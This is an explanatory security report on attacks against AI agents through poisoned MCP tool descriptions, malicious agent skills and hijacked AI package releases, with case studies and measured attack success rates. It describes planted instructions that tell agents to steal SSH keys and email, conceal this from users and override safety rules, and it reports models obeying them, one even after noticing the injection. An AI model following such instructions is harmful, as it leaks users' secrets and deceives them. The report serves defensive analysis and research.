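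On 1 April 2025 Invariant Labs, a start-up that sold security tools for agents, warned about hostile tool descriptions in its *MCP Security Notification* and named the attack "tool poisoning". The notification describes two experiments with Cursor.

In the first, a server offered a tool that added two numbers and also had a free-text note field. The tool's description instructed the model to read the user's SSH key and the file that lists the user's MCP servers, which often contains passwords for them, and to put both into the note. It also instructed the model not to mention this and to talk about arithmetic. The agent complied. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog didn't show the whole note, so the user would have thought she was approving a sum.

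The second experiment used two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a hostile one with another adding tool. In the adding tool's description, Invariant claimed that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send every message to a certain address. The agent then sent the user's email to the attacker's address, although the user had named a different recipient. The attack worked without a call to the adding tool, so a log of the tools used would have shown only the trusted email tool.

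This works because the client puts the descriptions from all connected servers into the same context, so the model may treat a statement about the email tool as true even if it came from the adding tool's description. By contrast, a comment in one Python package saying that all email must go to a certain address would not affect other packages. The specification recommends that clients add a prefix to tool names so that two servers' tools don't get mixed up, but an attacker can put the prefixed name in the description too.

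Invariant tested only one client, gave no success rate and had a product to sell. The attacker also has to guess which other tools the victim has, though that isn't hard for common ones like email. The protocol's maintainers have since accepted the general point, writing in a post on tool annotations that the risk depends on the whole session and not on any one server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An agent that can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages out gives an attacker what they need to steal that data, even if each ability comes from a different server and none of the servers is malicious.

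### The postmark-mcp case, September 2025

The security vendor Koi called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Its descriptions contained nothing unusual. Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, had an MCP server on GitHub but, according to Postmark, had not published it on npm. Somebody else copied the code and published it there as postmark-mcp.

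Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied (BCC) every email an agent sent with the tool to an address on a domain that Koi linked to another of the developer's projects. These emails could have included password resets, invoices and internal memos, but the line didn't give the developer access to anyone's inbox or to email sent by other means.

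Even a model immune to prompt injection would not have prevented this, because the server added the extra recipient after it received the arguments and then reported success as usual. A user who read the arguments before approving the call would also have seen nothing wrong, whereas in Invariant's email experiment the user could have spotted the wrong address.

Koi says its software flagged the new version. Koi contacted the developer, who didn't answer but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept working and sending out email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public malware record dated 26 September, marks the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 onward.

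Nobody knows how many people had email stolen. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, but called this a guess. The only measured figure behind it was 1,500 downloads a week, which is not a count of users. Koi assumed that 20% of those downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation, and that each of the resulting 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

The dates weaken the estimate further. Koi described a tool that can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version, and gives 1,643 downloads in total. If that is right, the estimate of 1,500 downloads a week is close to the total the package ever had, and some of those downloads were of the harmless versions.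 The developer never explained himself, but fifteen harmless releases in two days also look more like preparation than like an honest developer changing his mind.

### A vulnerable server, for contrast

Anthropic publishes a server that lets an agent work with files, but only in folders the user has chosen. In 2025 the security vendor Cymulate found that the server checked only whether a requested path began with the path of a permitted folder. An agent given access to /work/app could therefore also access /work/app-secrets. Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53110, that July.

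An attacker still needed some way to make the agent request the wrong folder. Users of the file server had to update to be safe, but in the postmark-mcp case the update itself had created the risk.

Such flaws are common. Shaikh and Montaruli cite 14 vulnerability records that the firm OX Security obtained for MCP software, and a survey that found 40.55% of 7,973 remote servers required no authentication. A missing login may be a dangerous oversight, though a public weather service may reasonably choose not to require one.

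### Local and remote servers

postmark-mcp was a local server, meaning that its users downloaded it and ran it on their own machines. A malicious local server can do whatever the user's account can, including reading files that the agent never opens. But each version is a set of files, which the user can keep, hash and compare with the official source. It changes only when something downloads a new version. This may happen more often than users realise, because the command that starts a server often asks for the latest version. Microsoft's instructions for its browser server are an example.

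A remote server runs on its operator's computers, so the operator can change the code, the descriptions or the answers at any time without users downloading anything. The client can compare current descriptions with earlier ones, but it can't detect changes to the code. If postmark-mcp had been remote, the developer could have added the hidden recipient for a week and then removed it, and Koi would have had no new release to examine.

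Under the July 2026 rules, the server also sets how long the client should treat a tool list as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example. It can send notices of changes to clients that have requested them. Both features help honest operators, but they mean that clients routinely accept new tool descriptions during the working day.

The operator of a remote server, on the other hand, can't read the user's disk. He gets only what the agent sends him and whatever access to online accounts the user has granted. To steal anything else, he has to get the agent to fetch it with its other tools, which depends largely on whether the model follows his instructions.

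### How often agents obey

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, tested this with 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of building an agent (11 frameworks and OpenAI's plain API). The hostile instruction was in a tool's description in 26 of the scenarios and in places such as input fields and results in the others. Each agent had one harmless server with five working tools and one hostile server. A separate web server simulated the attacker's server and recorded whatever it received.

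This made 9,720 combinations, and the attack succeeded in 2,113 of them, which Shaikh and Montaruli report as 22.9%. (That percentage implies a total of about 9,200, so some 500 combinations probably gave no usable result.) In 64.9% of the successes, the evidence was that the agent had called the attacker's tool. In another 23.0%, the agent had contacted the attacker's web server. A planted secret verifiably reached that server in only the remaining 12.1%, which is about 256 confirmed thefts, or just under 3% of all usable runs.

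Success rates varied widely between models. The attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% of the time against Amazon's Nova Pro. They succeeded in 8 of 530 runs against Claude Opus 4.8, which in 223 other runs refused and cited the poisoned description as the reason. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes wrote that it had found a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

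The choice of framework mattered much less. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of them, a difference that chance could easily produce, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence against poisoned tools in any framework's code. Pydantic AI and AG2 had lower rates, 16.6% and 4.6%, as a side effect of other design choices. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, and AG2 restricts how tool calls run.

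The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but they come from a fixed set of scenarios, mostly built on published techniques. An attacker who kept rewriting a description until Claude Fable 5 followed it might succeed more than 0.4% of the time.

Older models did far worse in a smaller test in *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 32 cases five times on each of eight models from 2024 and 2025, and counted an attack as successful only if it left evidence such as a new file or a server log entry. Attacks' average success rate ranged from 72.3% on Qwen3 32B to 99.7% on GPT-4o. The agents nearly always finished the user's real task as well, so the user would have had little reason to be suspicious.

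Liu and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions more carefully. That may have been true of the models they tested, but Shaikh and Montaruli's results for the newer Claude models suggest the opposite. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the cases, the models and the definitions of success all differ.

Liu and colleagues also compared new tools with familiar ones that an attacker had altered. Attacks through the altered tools succeeded more often, at 95.2% against 82.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's trust in familiar tools. If they are right, relying on a tool's good record is risky. But the different disguises for the attacker's instructions may explain part of the gap. The new tools presented the instructions as a requirement for the tool to work, while the altered ones presented them as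 routine maintenance.

### What the protocol and the registries changed

Invariant had asked MCP clients to show users the full tool descriptions, to pin them by recording a hash and rejecting any later change, and to separate servers from each other more strictly. Ten days after the warning, it released a scanner for poisoned and altered tools (Invariant Labs, *Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025).

Most of the protocol's binding changes have concerned access tokens, the keys that let a server act in a user's online accounts. In June 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) began requiring clients to state which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain one that works elsewhere. The July 2026 version requires clients to check which login service sent a response, if the response names one, and forbids them to reuse one service's credentials with another. Model Context Protocol (2026)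 says the check fixes a flaw that could let clients confuse two login services. These fixes are worthwhile, but they wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp or either of Invariant's experiments.

The specification mostly gives advice on defending against hostile tools. The November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommends that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show users what they are about to send, check results before the model sees them and keep logs. It requires servers to sanitize their output, but a hostile server will not comply. The full list of changes for July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes no requirement to pin tool descriptions or to ask the user again when one changes.

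Servers can also label their tools, but a malicious server can apply the label "read-only" to a tool that deletes files. Clients must therefore distrust labels from servers they have no reason to trust. GitHub and OpenAI staff have proposed further labels for trust and for sensitive data, but their proposal was still a Model Context Protocol draft in 2026.

The project also opened a preview of an official MCP registry in September 2025, though work on it had begun before anyone discovered postmark-mcp. To publish in the registry under a company's name, a developer has to prove control of the company's GitHub account or web domain. This makes impersonation harder, but it doesn't help users who search npm directly.

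Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about poisoned tools to four vendors, and the vendors rejected all five. They conclude that nobody in the chain accepts responsibility. The protocol's maintainers say firm guarantees belong in network controls and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach). Checking the text of tool descriptions is at best a partial answer. A scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built from commonly recommended checks caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly rejected 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions.

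## From January 2026: malicious agent skills

A skill mostly gives an agent directions for using the tools it already has, whereas an MCP server gives it new tools. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard two months later. By the end of January 2026, criminals were uploading hundreds of malicious skills.

### What a skill contains and how an agent uses it

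*The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* (Janus and Simpson, 2026) describes the layout of a skill's folder. The main file, SKILL.md, opens with a header that gives the skill's name and description and may list the programs and settings the skill needs. Instructions in ordinary prose follow, sometimes with commands to run. The folder may also hold scripts and other documents.

An agent may have dozens of skills, and reading all of them before each task would fill its context. The cloud and security company Akamai explains that the client therefore loads only the descriptions at first, and the agent opens a skill when a task calls for it. Suppose a programmer asks her agent to prepare a program for release. The model finds a skill with a matching description, reads its SKILL.md and starts on the steps. Step 3 might be to run a script in the folder, and step 4 might be to read a second document, signing.md,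 if the machine has no signing key. If the machine already has a key, the agent won't open signing.md. A reviewer who reads only SKILL.md won't see what signing.md contains.

Any of these steps can be the attack. Plenty of honest skills contain an instruction like "First install the helper program from this page." The instruction is malicious if the program on that page, which is outside the skill's folder, is malicious. The agent carries out the attack by following the instruction. OpenClaw makes this particularly easy because, according to Janus and Simpson, it relies almost entirely on one tool, which runs shell commands, so an attacker only has to write the command in the skill.

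The agent carries out these instructions with its own permissions. A skill's instructions are text in the agent's context, so when the model acts on them, the command comes from the agent, under the user's account. Phone apps, by contrast, run separately, so a phone can give one app access to the user's contacts and deny it to another. Unit 42 notes that nothing isolates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can also act through accounts where the agent is already logged in. A sandbox helps only as far as it limits the agent itself. If the agent can read the programmer's SSH keys and change her company's code, the author of any skill she installs can try to make it do both.

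### ClawHavoc on ClawHub

OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, became popular within weeks, and its registry ClawHub grew with it. The Hacker News reports that anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish there. OpenSourceMalware, which keeps records of malicious packages, dates the first 28 malicious skills to 27–29 January 2026. A second group of 386 followed between 31 January and 2 February.

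Around that time, Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. A researcher, Oren Yomtov, used an OpenClaw agent for the audit and checked its findings himself. Koi (2026) reported 341 malicious skills, or 11.9% of the registry, and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The 335 skills had professional-looking documentation that falsely listed a helper program called openclaw-agent as a requirement. Windows users had to download it as a password-protected ZIP file, which antivirus software can't scan. Mac users had to copy a script from a website and paste it into Terminal, the program for typing commands. The script displayed an innocent-looking address while it downloaded a second script, which downloaded the malware.

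On Macs, the malware appeared to be Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program recorded keystrokes, among other things.

Koi describes users following these instructions themselves, while The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes agents following them. Both could happen, since the same text works on users and agents. A model that refused suspicious commands would therefore have protected only some victims. An agent that relayed the requirement to its user might even have made it more convincing.

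The attackers disguised their skills as tools that appeal to many people or to wealthy ones. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 28 automatic updaters and 29 skills with names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool. (Its categories add up to 345, so a few skills probably appear twice.) According to The Decoder, a single account had published more than 300 malicious skills.

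The other six skills used different methods. Three offered a fake login tool. Two were search tools for the betting site Polymarket. Their code apparently worked, but one line among hundreds opened a reverse shell whenever the user ran a search. The last was a weather skill that sent OpenClaw's file of keys to an outside address.

Koi did not say how many victims there were. It reported the skills to ClawHub, and Steinberger added a button for users to report skills. ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three different users had reported it, and each user could have up to 20 reports open at a time. Hiding all 335 ClawHavoc skills this way would have taken 1,340 reports, or at least 67 users each using all 20 of their reports. The system also depended on users noticing the problem, usually after they had installed the skill. Removing one listing did little to stop a determined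 publisher. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill that ClawHub removed on 3 February and a variant, under a slightly different name, that stayed up and collected nearly 100 installations.

Steinberger then arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill on ClawHub, partly by using a language model to assess what the skill does, such as whether it downloads outside files. ClawHub automatically approves skills the scan finds harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day. This gives the registry an admission gate, which it had lacked, and the scan is well suited to catching the ClawHavoc skills because they were so alike. The Decoder notes that it can't reliably catch prompt injection, and Steinberger himself called it only one layer of defence.

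By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than double the earlier number. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen from 11.9% to under 8%.

### 98,380 skills, 157 confirmed

Koi's audit covered one registry during an attack. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two others, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them. The study also ran the suspicious skills to see what they did, while earlier studies had mostly relied on suspicious-looking text or code.

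| Stage | What the researchers did | Skills left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gathered the skills listed in both registries in January 2026 | 98,380 |
| Filtering | Searched scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns | 4,287 |
| Execution | Ran each skill in an isolated container and looked for suspicious actions | 762 |
| Manual review | Compared what the skill did with what its author said it did | 157 |

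Liu and colleagues could search scripts for typical pieces of code, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Searching doesn't work well for prose, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in many ways, so the researchers also had a language model, GPT-5.2, read each SKILL.md.

The containers held fake passwords and keys. The team invoked each skill three to five times with different requests and a 60-second limit, and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. A fake key leaving the container was strong evidence of theft. Weaker signs needed human judgement, because a password manager also reads passwords and a security testing tool may well carry out attacks. Two of the researchers reviewed all 762 skills separately, and a skill counted as malicious only if both judged it to be. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate tools of this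 kind.

The 157 confirmed skills are 0.16% of the collection, but the true number must be higher. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, which would add about 80 skills if the rate held for all 4,130. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds. Dormant triggers aren't necessarily malicious, but if most of these were, the total would be in the thousands. The team also didn't run the 94,093 skills that had passed the filter.

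The registries eventually removed all 157 skills, which Liu and colleagues take as independent confirmation of their findings. The removals provide some support, but a registry has little reason to keep a skill after receiving a malware report with evidence.

The difference between 0.16% and Koi's 11.9% is not evidence of a decline, because the registries and standards of proof differ. Other counts fall between the two. For example, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills. *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security firm ESET counted over 3,000 malicious skills among nearly 900,000.

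### Stealing data and redirecting the agent

The 157 skills contained 632 harmful elements, about four each. Liu and colleagues call these "vulnerabilities", although the attackers had put them there on purpose. The commonest were these:

| Pattern | Instances | Share of the 632 |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading and running outside code | 159 | 25.2% |
| Influencing the agent's decisions, for example to suppress warnings | 119 | 18.8% |
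| Collecting passwords and keys | 112 | 17.7% |
| Sending data to an outside server | 86 | 13.6% |
| Overriding the agent's instructions or safety rules | 39 | 6.2% |

Liu and colleagues found 532 of the 632 harmful elements (84.2%) in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in scripts. Only 209 of the 632 belonged to the patterns they class as instruction-level attacks, which work by persuading the model. At least 323 of the elements in SKILL.md files must therefore have been something else, such as download commands. A defender who scans only the scripts would miss both kinds, but a conventional scanner could find many of the commands if it also scanned SKILL.md.

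The team sorted most of the skills into two groups. The 110 "Data Thieves" downloaded and ran outside code but didn't try to override the agent's instructions. The 16 "Agent Hijackers" overrode the agent's instructions but didn't run outside code. Eight skills did both, and the remaining 23 did neither. Flow Nexus, which offered to automate workflows, appears to be one of the 23, judging by the patterns Liu and colleagues list for it. It searched the folders where programmers keep SSH and cloud keys, collected more keys from the environment variables and sent them to a supposed analytics service. A skill could therefore steal data without being classed as a "Data Thief".

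Email Skill is an example of the second method. Its author instructed the agent to blind-copy every message to an outside address without asking the user's permission or mentioning it. The developer of postmark-mcp had stolen email the same way, but with a line of code that no model saw. Email Skill worked only if the model followed the instruction, so a model that resisted such instructions would have prevented the theft. In another skill, Slack Bridge, the author banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

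Liu and colleagues describe the hijackers' aim as control rather than data theft, but that description fits Email Skill badly because its whole purpose was to copy private email. The groups seem to differ more in method than in aim. A Data Thief typically contacts a server unrelated to the advertised task, which monitoring software can detect. A hijacked agent may use only its ordinary tools, so someone watching the network would see what looks like normal email traffic.

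The separation between the groups is also less certain than it appears, because one publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills. Each posed as a product of a different brand, but all were built from the same template and contained the same assurances that the user's credentials would stay private. Nearly all of them collected credentials and ran outside code, so they account for most of the Data Thieves. Without this publisher, only about 25 to 35 Data Thieves would remain, compared with 16 hijackers. The study shows two ways of attacking through a skill, but it can't establish which one attackers in general prefer.

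Liu and colleagues discuss six skills separately, as attacks on the agent's own platform. In Plan Refine, the attacker redirected all the agent's requests for Claude to his own server, which substituted another model and could read every prompt and file that passed through it. Another skill copied a legitimate one for making presentations. The attacker had added three lines to nearly 500, telling the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files. Someone skimming the copy would probably have missed these lines, but comparing it with the original would have revealed them immediately.

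### A link whose contents changed

Koi and Liu et al. examined only what was in each skill, or behind its links, on the day they looked. In June 2026 the security firm AIR reported an experiment that exploited this limit. AIR had published a skill, brand-landingpage, that offered to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR sent the agent for installation instructions to a documentation page on a domain that resembled the product's name but belonged to AIR.

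The Hacker News (2026) gives AIR's account of what followed. At first, the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation. AIR got the skill into a popular marketplace repository, with about 36,000 GitHub stars, and advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

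Other people can check part of this. The registry skills.sh publishes the results of its security audits, and Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) records that one copy of the skill passed on 23 April. The audit noticed the link but mistook the look-alike domain for the vendor's own. Gen Agent Trust Hub also records that another copy passed on 2 May. In September, the software trainer Johannes Hoppe found the skill's file still online in the marketplace repository. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the file and finds no malicious line. AIR had told the agent to treat the linked documentation as "ground truth", to install the software if it was missing and not to trouble the user with the details, all of which an honest author might write about a new and fast-changing tool.

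The existence of the skill, its clean audits and the misleading link are therefore well supported. No independent source has confirmed the figure of 26,000, the corporate accounts or AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of the agents, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The replacement of the page also seems to rest mainly on AIR's word, but it is plausible because a website's owner can change its pages.

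Checking a hash would not have helped here, because the skill's own files never changed. A user who pinned the exact version the auditors had approved would still have received the new instructions. For this reason, Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch content from outside addresses. To cover such a skill, a reviewer would have to either forbid the link or save a copy of the linked page and make the agent use that copy.

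### The clones on skills.sh

Criminals used a similar delay a few weeks later, but changed the skill's own files. In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a campaign on skills.sh, owned by the web hosting company Vercel. The campaign mainly targeted users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose developers publish skills for it.

On 2 July, someone using the GitHub name karli-paperclip created an organisation with a name close to Paperclip's and copied the whole project into it. On 5 July, the cloned skills appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the originals. The next day, the attacker added malicious code to the surrounding project but did not change the skills. On 11 July, the attacker released a harmful update to the skills themselves, a tactic ATLAS calls a rug pull.

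The attacker hid the new instruction in a secondary document, setup-installation.md, which the agent was to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Each skill's main file still described a legitimate task. Some skills contained no harmful command but referred the agent to another skill in the family, which led to the setup document. There the attacker described the malicious copy of Paperclip as the only supported version and warned the agent against the genuine package. An agent that followed the instructions downloaded a program that searched more than 100 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker.

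The same person also uploaded malicious packages to PyPI, where defenders identified one within two hours and another within one hour. The skills remained on skills.sh for 22 days after the harmful update and repeatedly appeared on its list of trending skills. The packages were slightly easier to detect because they contained the stealing program itself, whereas the skills contained only directions for fetching it. Still, the difference suggests that far fewer people, or less capable tools, were watching skills for malicious updates.

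Zenity found the campaign late on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of its report. By then the skills.sh counters showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* refers to victims in its headline, but the article explains that the installs were not unique users. Zenity says it doesn't know how many victims there were.

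The number of users who installed these skills is probably far below 1.7 million. That total adds up the counters of separate skills from the same repository, so a user who installed six of them counted six times. Several of the skills had individual counts near 300,000, as would be expected if most people or machines installed the whole set. In that case, the 1.7 million would represent about 300,000 installations of the set. Like Hugging Face's download counts, the counters may also include repeat and automated installs.

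Some installs happened before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. Copies from that week stayed clean unless the user or a program updated them. Even a malicious copy worked only if the agent opened the setup document and followed it, which was unnecessary if Paperclip was already running. The attacker may also have inflated the install counts. Zenity doesn't allege this, but one skill already showed 2,264 installs on the first day on record, only three days after an unknown account had created the clone. The number of people who lost credentials could be in the hundreds or the tens of thousands, and there isn't enough public evidence to narrow it down.

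The harmless period mattered mainly because it built the skills' reputation. When the setup document turned malicious on 11 July, the family was eighth on the day's trending list, with 46,600 installs across six skills. Anyone who chose a skill by its popularity, or by a scan from the previous week, would have relied on evidence about different content. Pinning would have worked here, unlike in AIR's experiment. A user who had reviewed the skills on 6 July and kept that exact commit would never have received the new setup document. Her copy would still have come from an impostor, but it would have been harmless.

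According to TechRadar, Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty listings whose names somebody had reserved, apparently for later use. Scans can't detect anything malicious in those listings while they are empty. As with postmark-mcp, removing the listings did not delete installed copies or any copies that other projects had made, so users have to find and delete those themselves.

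## From February 2026: hijacked releases of AI packages and coding tools

The attacker behind the Paperclip clones had to build a following before poisoning them. Stealing a publishing credential removes that step, because the harmful version appears under the real project's name and reaches its existing users. Attackers had hijacked releases of Ultralytics and Amazon Q in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the same thing happened to a series of AI packages and coding tools, and some of the attackers used each hijacked release to search for credentials that would let them hijack another.

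### From one stolen key to the next release

Suppose an attacker has a maintainer's key for publishing a small Python library. The attacker takes the latest version, adds a program that steals passwords and keys, and publishes the result as a routine update. A few thousand machines install it within hours. Most belong to people who publish nothing, but a few belong to maintainers of other packages, and their publishing credentials are among the stolen files. The attacker can then release harmful versions of those packages too, which reach new groups of users.

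Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes a criminal group, TeamPCP, that quietly steals credentials and then uses them for supply chain attacks. An August 2025 attack on Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, had shown how quickly attackers can reuse stolen credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* reports that the malicious versions were available for five hours and 20 minutes. The malware prompted AI tools on victims' machines, including Claude and Gemini, to search for files containing secrets. Two days after the first malicious release, researchers disclosed that attackers were using stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

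Trusted Publishing is meant to break this chain by removing the need for a publishing key on the maintainer's laptop. According to the security firm Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023), the build service instead issues a signed statement of which repository and workflow is running, and PyPI checks it before accepting a release. But an attacker who takes over the workflow can still publish, as happened with the first two malicious Ultralytics releases.

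### Why AI developers' machines are rich targets

A programmer's machine usually holds source code, open login sessions, cloud keys and connections to the systems that build and release software. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, points out that AI coding tools now have access to all of this, and that agents can run commands and read local secrets on their own.

Machines used for AI work also hold keys to AI services, which are easy to turn into money. A thief can use a stolen key to run expensive models at the victim's expense, which security firms call LLMjacking. LiteLLM is an especially attractive target because many companies run it as a gateway, a server that passes all their requests to model providers. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* notes that the gateway stores the keys for every AI provider the organisation uses, so one break-in can expose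 them all.

The attackers probably chose their targets deliberately. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes a researcher at the security vendor Endor Labs, who observed that TeamPCP had gone after two security scanners, Trivy and KICS, and then an AI gateway. All three tend to run on machines that hold valuable credentials.

### Cline, 17 February

On 17 February someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program for Cline, an open-source coding agent. The only change was an installation script that also installed the agent OpenClaw, according to the maintainers' advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The version was available for about eight hours, and the security vendor StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. Microsoft's threat intelligence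 team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected.

The harm was probably small, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start the background service that lets it operate. But the same access would have let the attacker install a password stealer.

The token theft may also have involved an AI agent. Since December 2025, Cline had used Claude to respond automatically to new issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on its GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that this bot had far more permissions than it needed. A stranger could hide instructions in an issue's title and eventually reach the project's release credentials. The token could plausibly have been stolen this way, but The Hacker News reported that it was unclear who had hijacked the release or why.

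Cline revoked the token and added support for publishing through GitHub's build service. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs advised other projects making this change to disable their old tokens, which Ultralytics had apparently not done in 2024.

### LiteLLM, 24 March and 21 October

Attackers hijacked LiteLLM's releases twice in seven months, by different methods. According to the maintainers' *Security Update* (2026), in the first attack the attacker bypassed the project's build process and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the first at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes.

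The maintainers suspect the compromise began with the attack on the security scanner Trivy, which Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* dates to 19 March, five days earlier. A poisoned scanner in a build system can read any credentials that system holds, which would explain how the attacker could publish as LiteLLM.

The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets. It was discovered because the attacker made a mistake. Without it, they might have had much longer than 40 minutes. In the second version, the malware ran whenever Python started, and it then started another Python process, which ran the malware again. This repeated until one developer's machine ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings, and Snyk reports that the news reached several forums within the hour.

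Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as a dependency. Help Net Security reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. This is better evidence of harm than a download count, but it doesn't show how serious each case was, since a domain could appear in the archive because of one unimportant password.

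After March, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing, moved its releases to a private repository and restricted publishing to an account tied to one laptop in its office, according to IT-Administrator. The October attacker got past these measures without stealing a publishing credential. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) relays the maintainers' reconstruction of the attack.

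| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to a platform on which it ran agents. The team soon noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. |
| 10 October | The attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's organisation account. With the owner's access, the attacker obtained two engineers' tokens. |
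| Week of 21 October | LiteLLM temporarily relaxed its approval rule, so that any two engineers could make a release. |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker switched off protections on the code and made the release pipeline use a repository with a lookalike name. |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI. The attacker had started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. |
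| 12:06 | A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported the attack. |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantined the release. |

Trusted Publishing could not stop this release, because it came from the approved workflow. The requirement to use the office laptop would probably have been the hardest rule for the attacker to get around, but LiteLLM had suspended it that week. The attacker had been inside for 11 days by then and may have been waiting for such a chance, or the timing may have been luck.

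TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that several security firms spotted the hijacked LiteLLM release within six minutes. Users could still install it from PyPI for more than an hour and a half after that.

The attacker mainly wanted access to AI models. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes the maintainers' conclusion that the target was "upstream inference API tokens", the keys that give LiteLLM's users paid access to model providers. The malware also looked for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which models the stolen AWS keys gave access to, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*.

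Early news reports give a different origin for the stolen tokens because they are based on LiteLLM's status updates from 21 October. In those updates, LiteLLM suggested that the tokens had leaked through log files and that the attacker had used a recently patched flaw. LiteLLM has since acknowledged that parts of those updates were wrong and treats its 23 October analysis as the definitive account.

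### Worms among AI packages, and Tensorlake on 8 October

A worm is malware that spreads by itself. A worm that spreads through a package registry searches an infected machine for a publishing credential, lists the packages that credential controls, and publishes infected versions of them. It then does the same on the machines of people who install those versions. The attacker doesn't have to choose each target, and the worm can spread faster than people can read the alerts.

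On 11 May, researchers at the security vendor Aikido found Mini Shai-Hulud, the largest such campaign to reach AI packages in 2026. LiteLLM, which was not affected, reports that the campaign produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, the library Python programs use to call Mistral's models.

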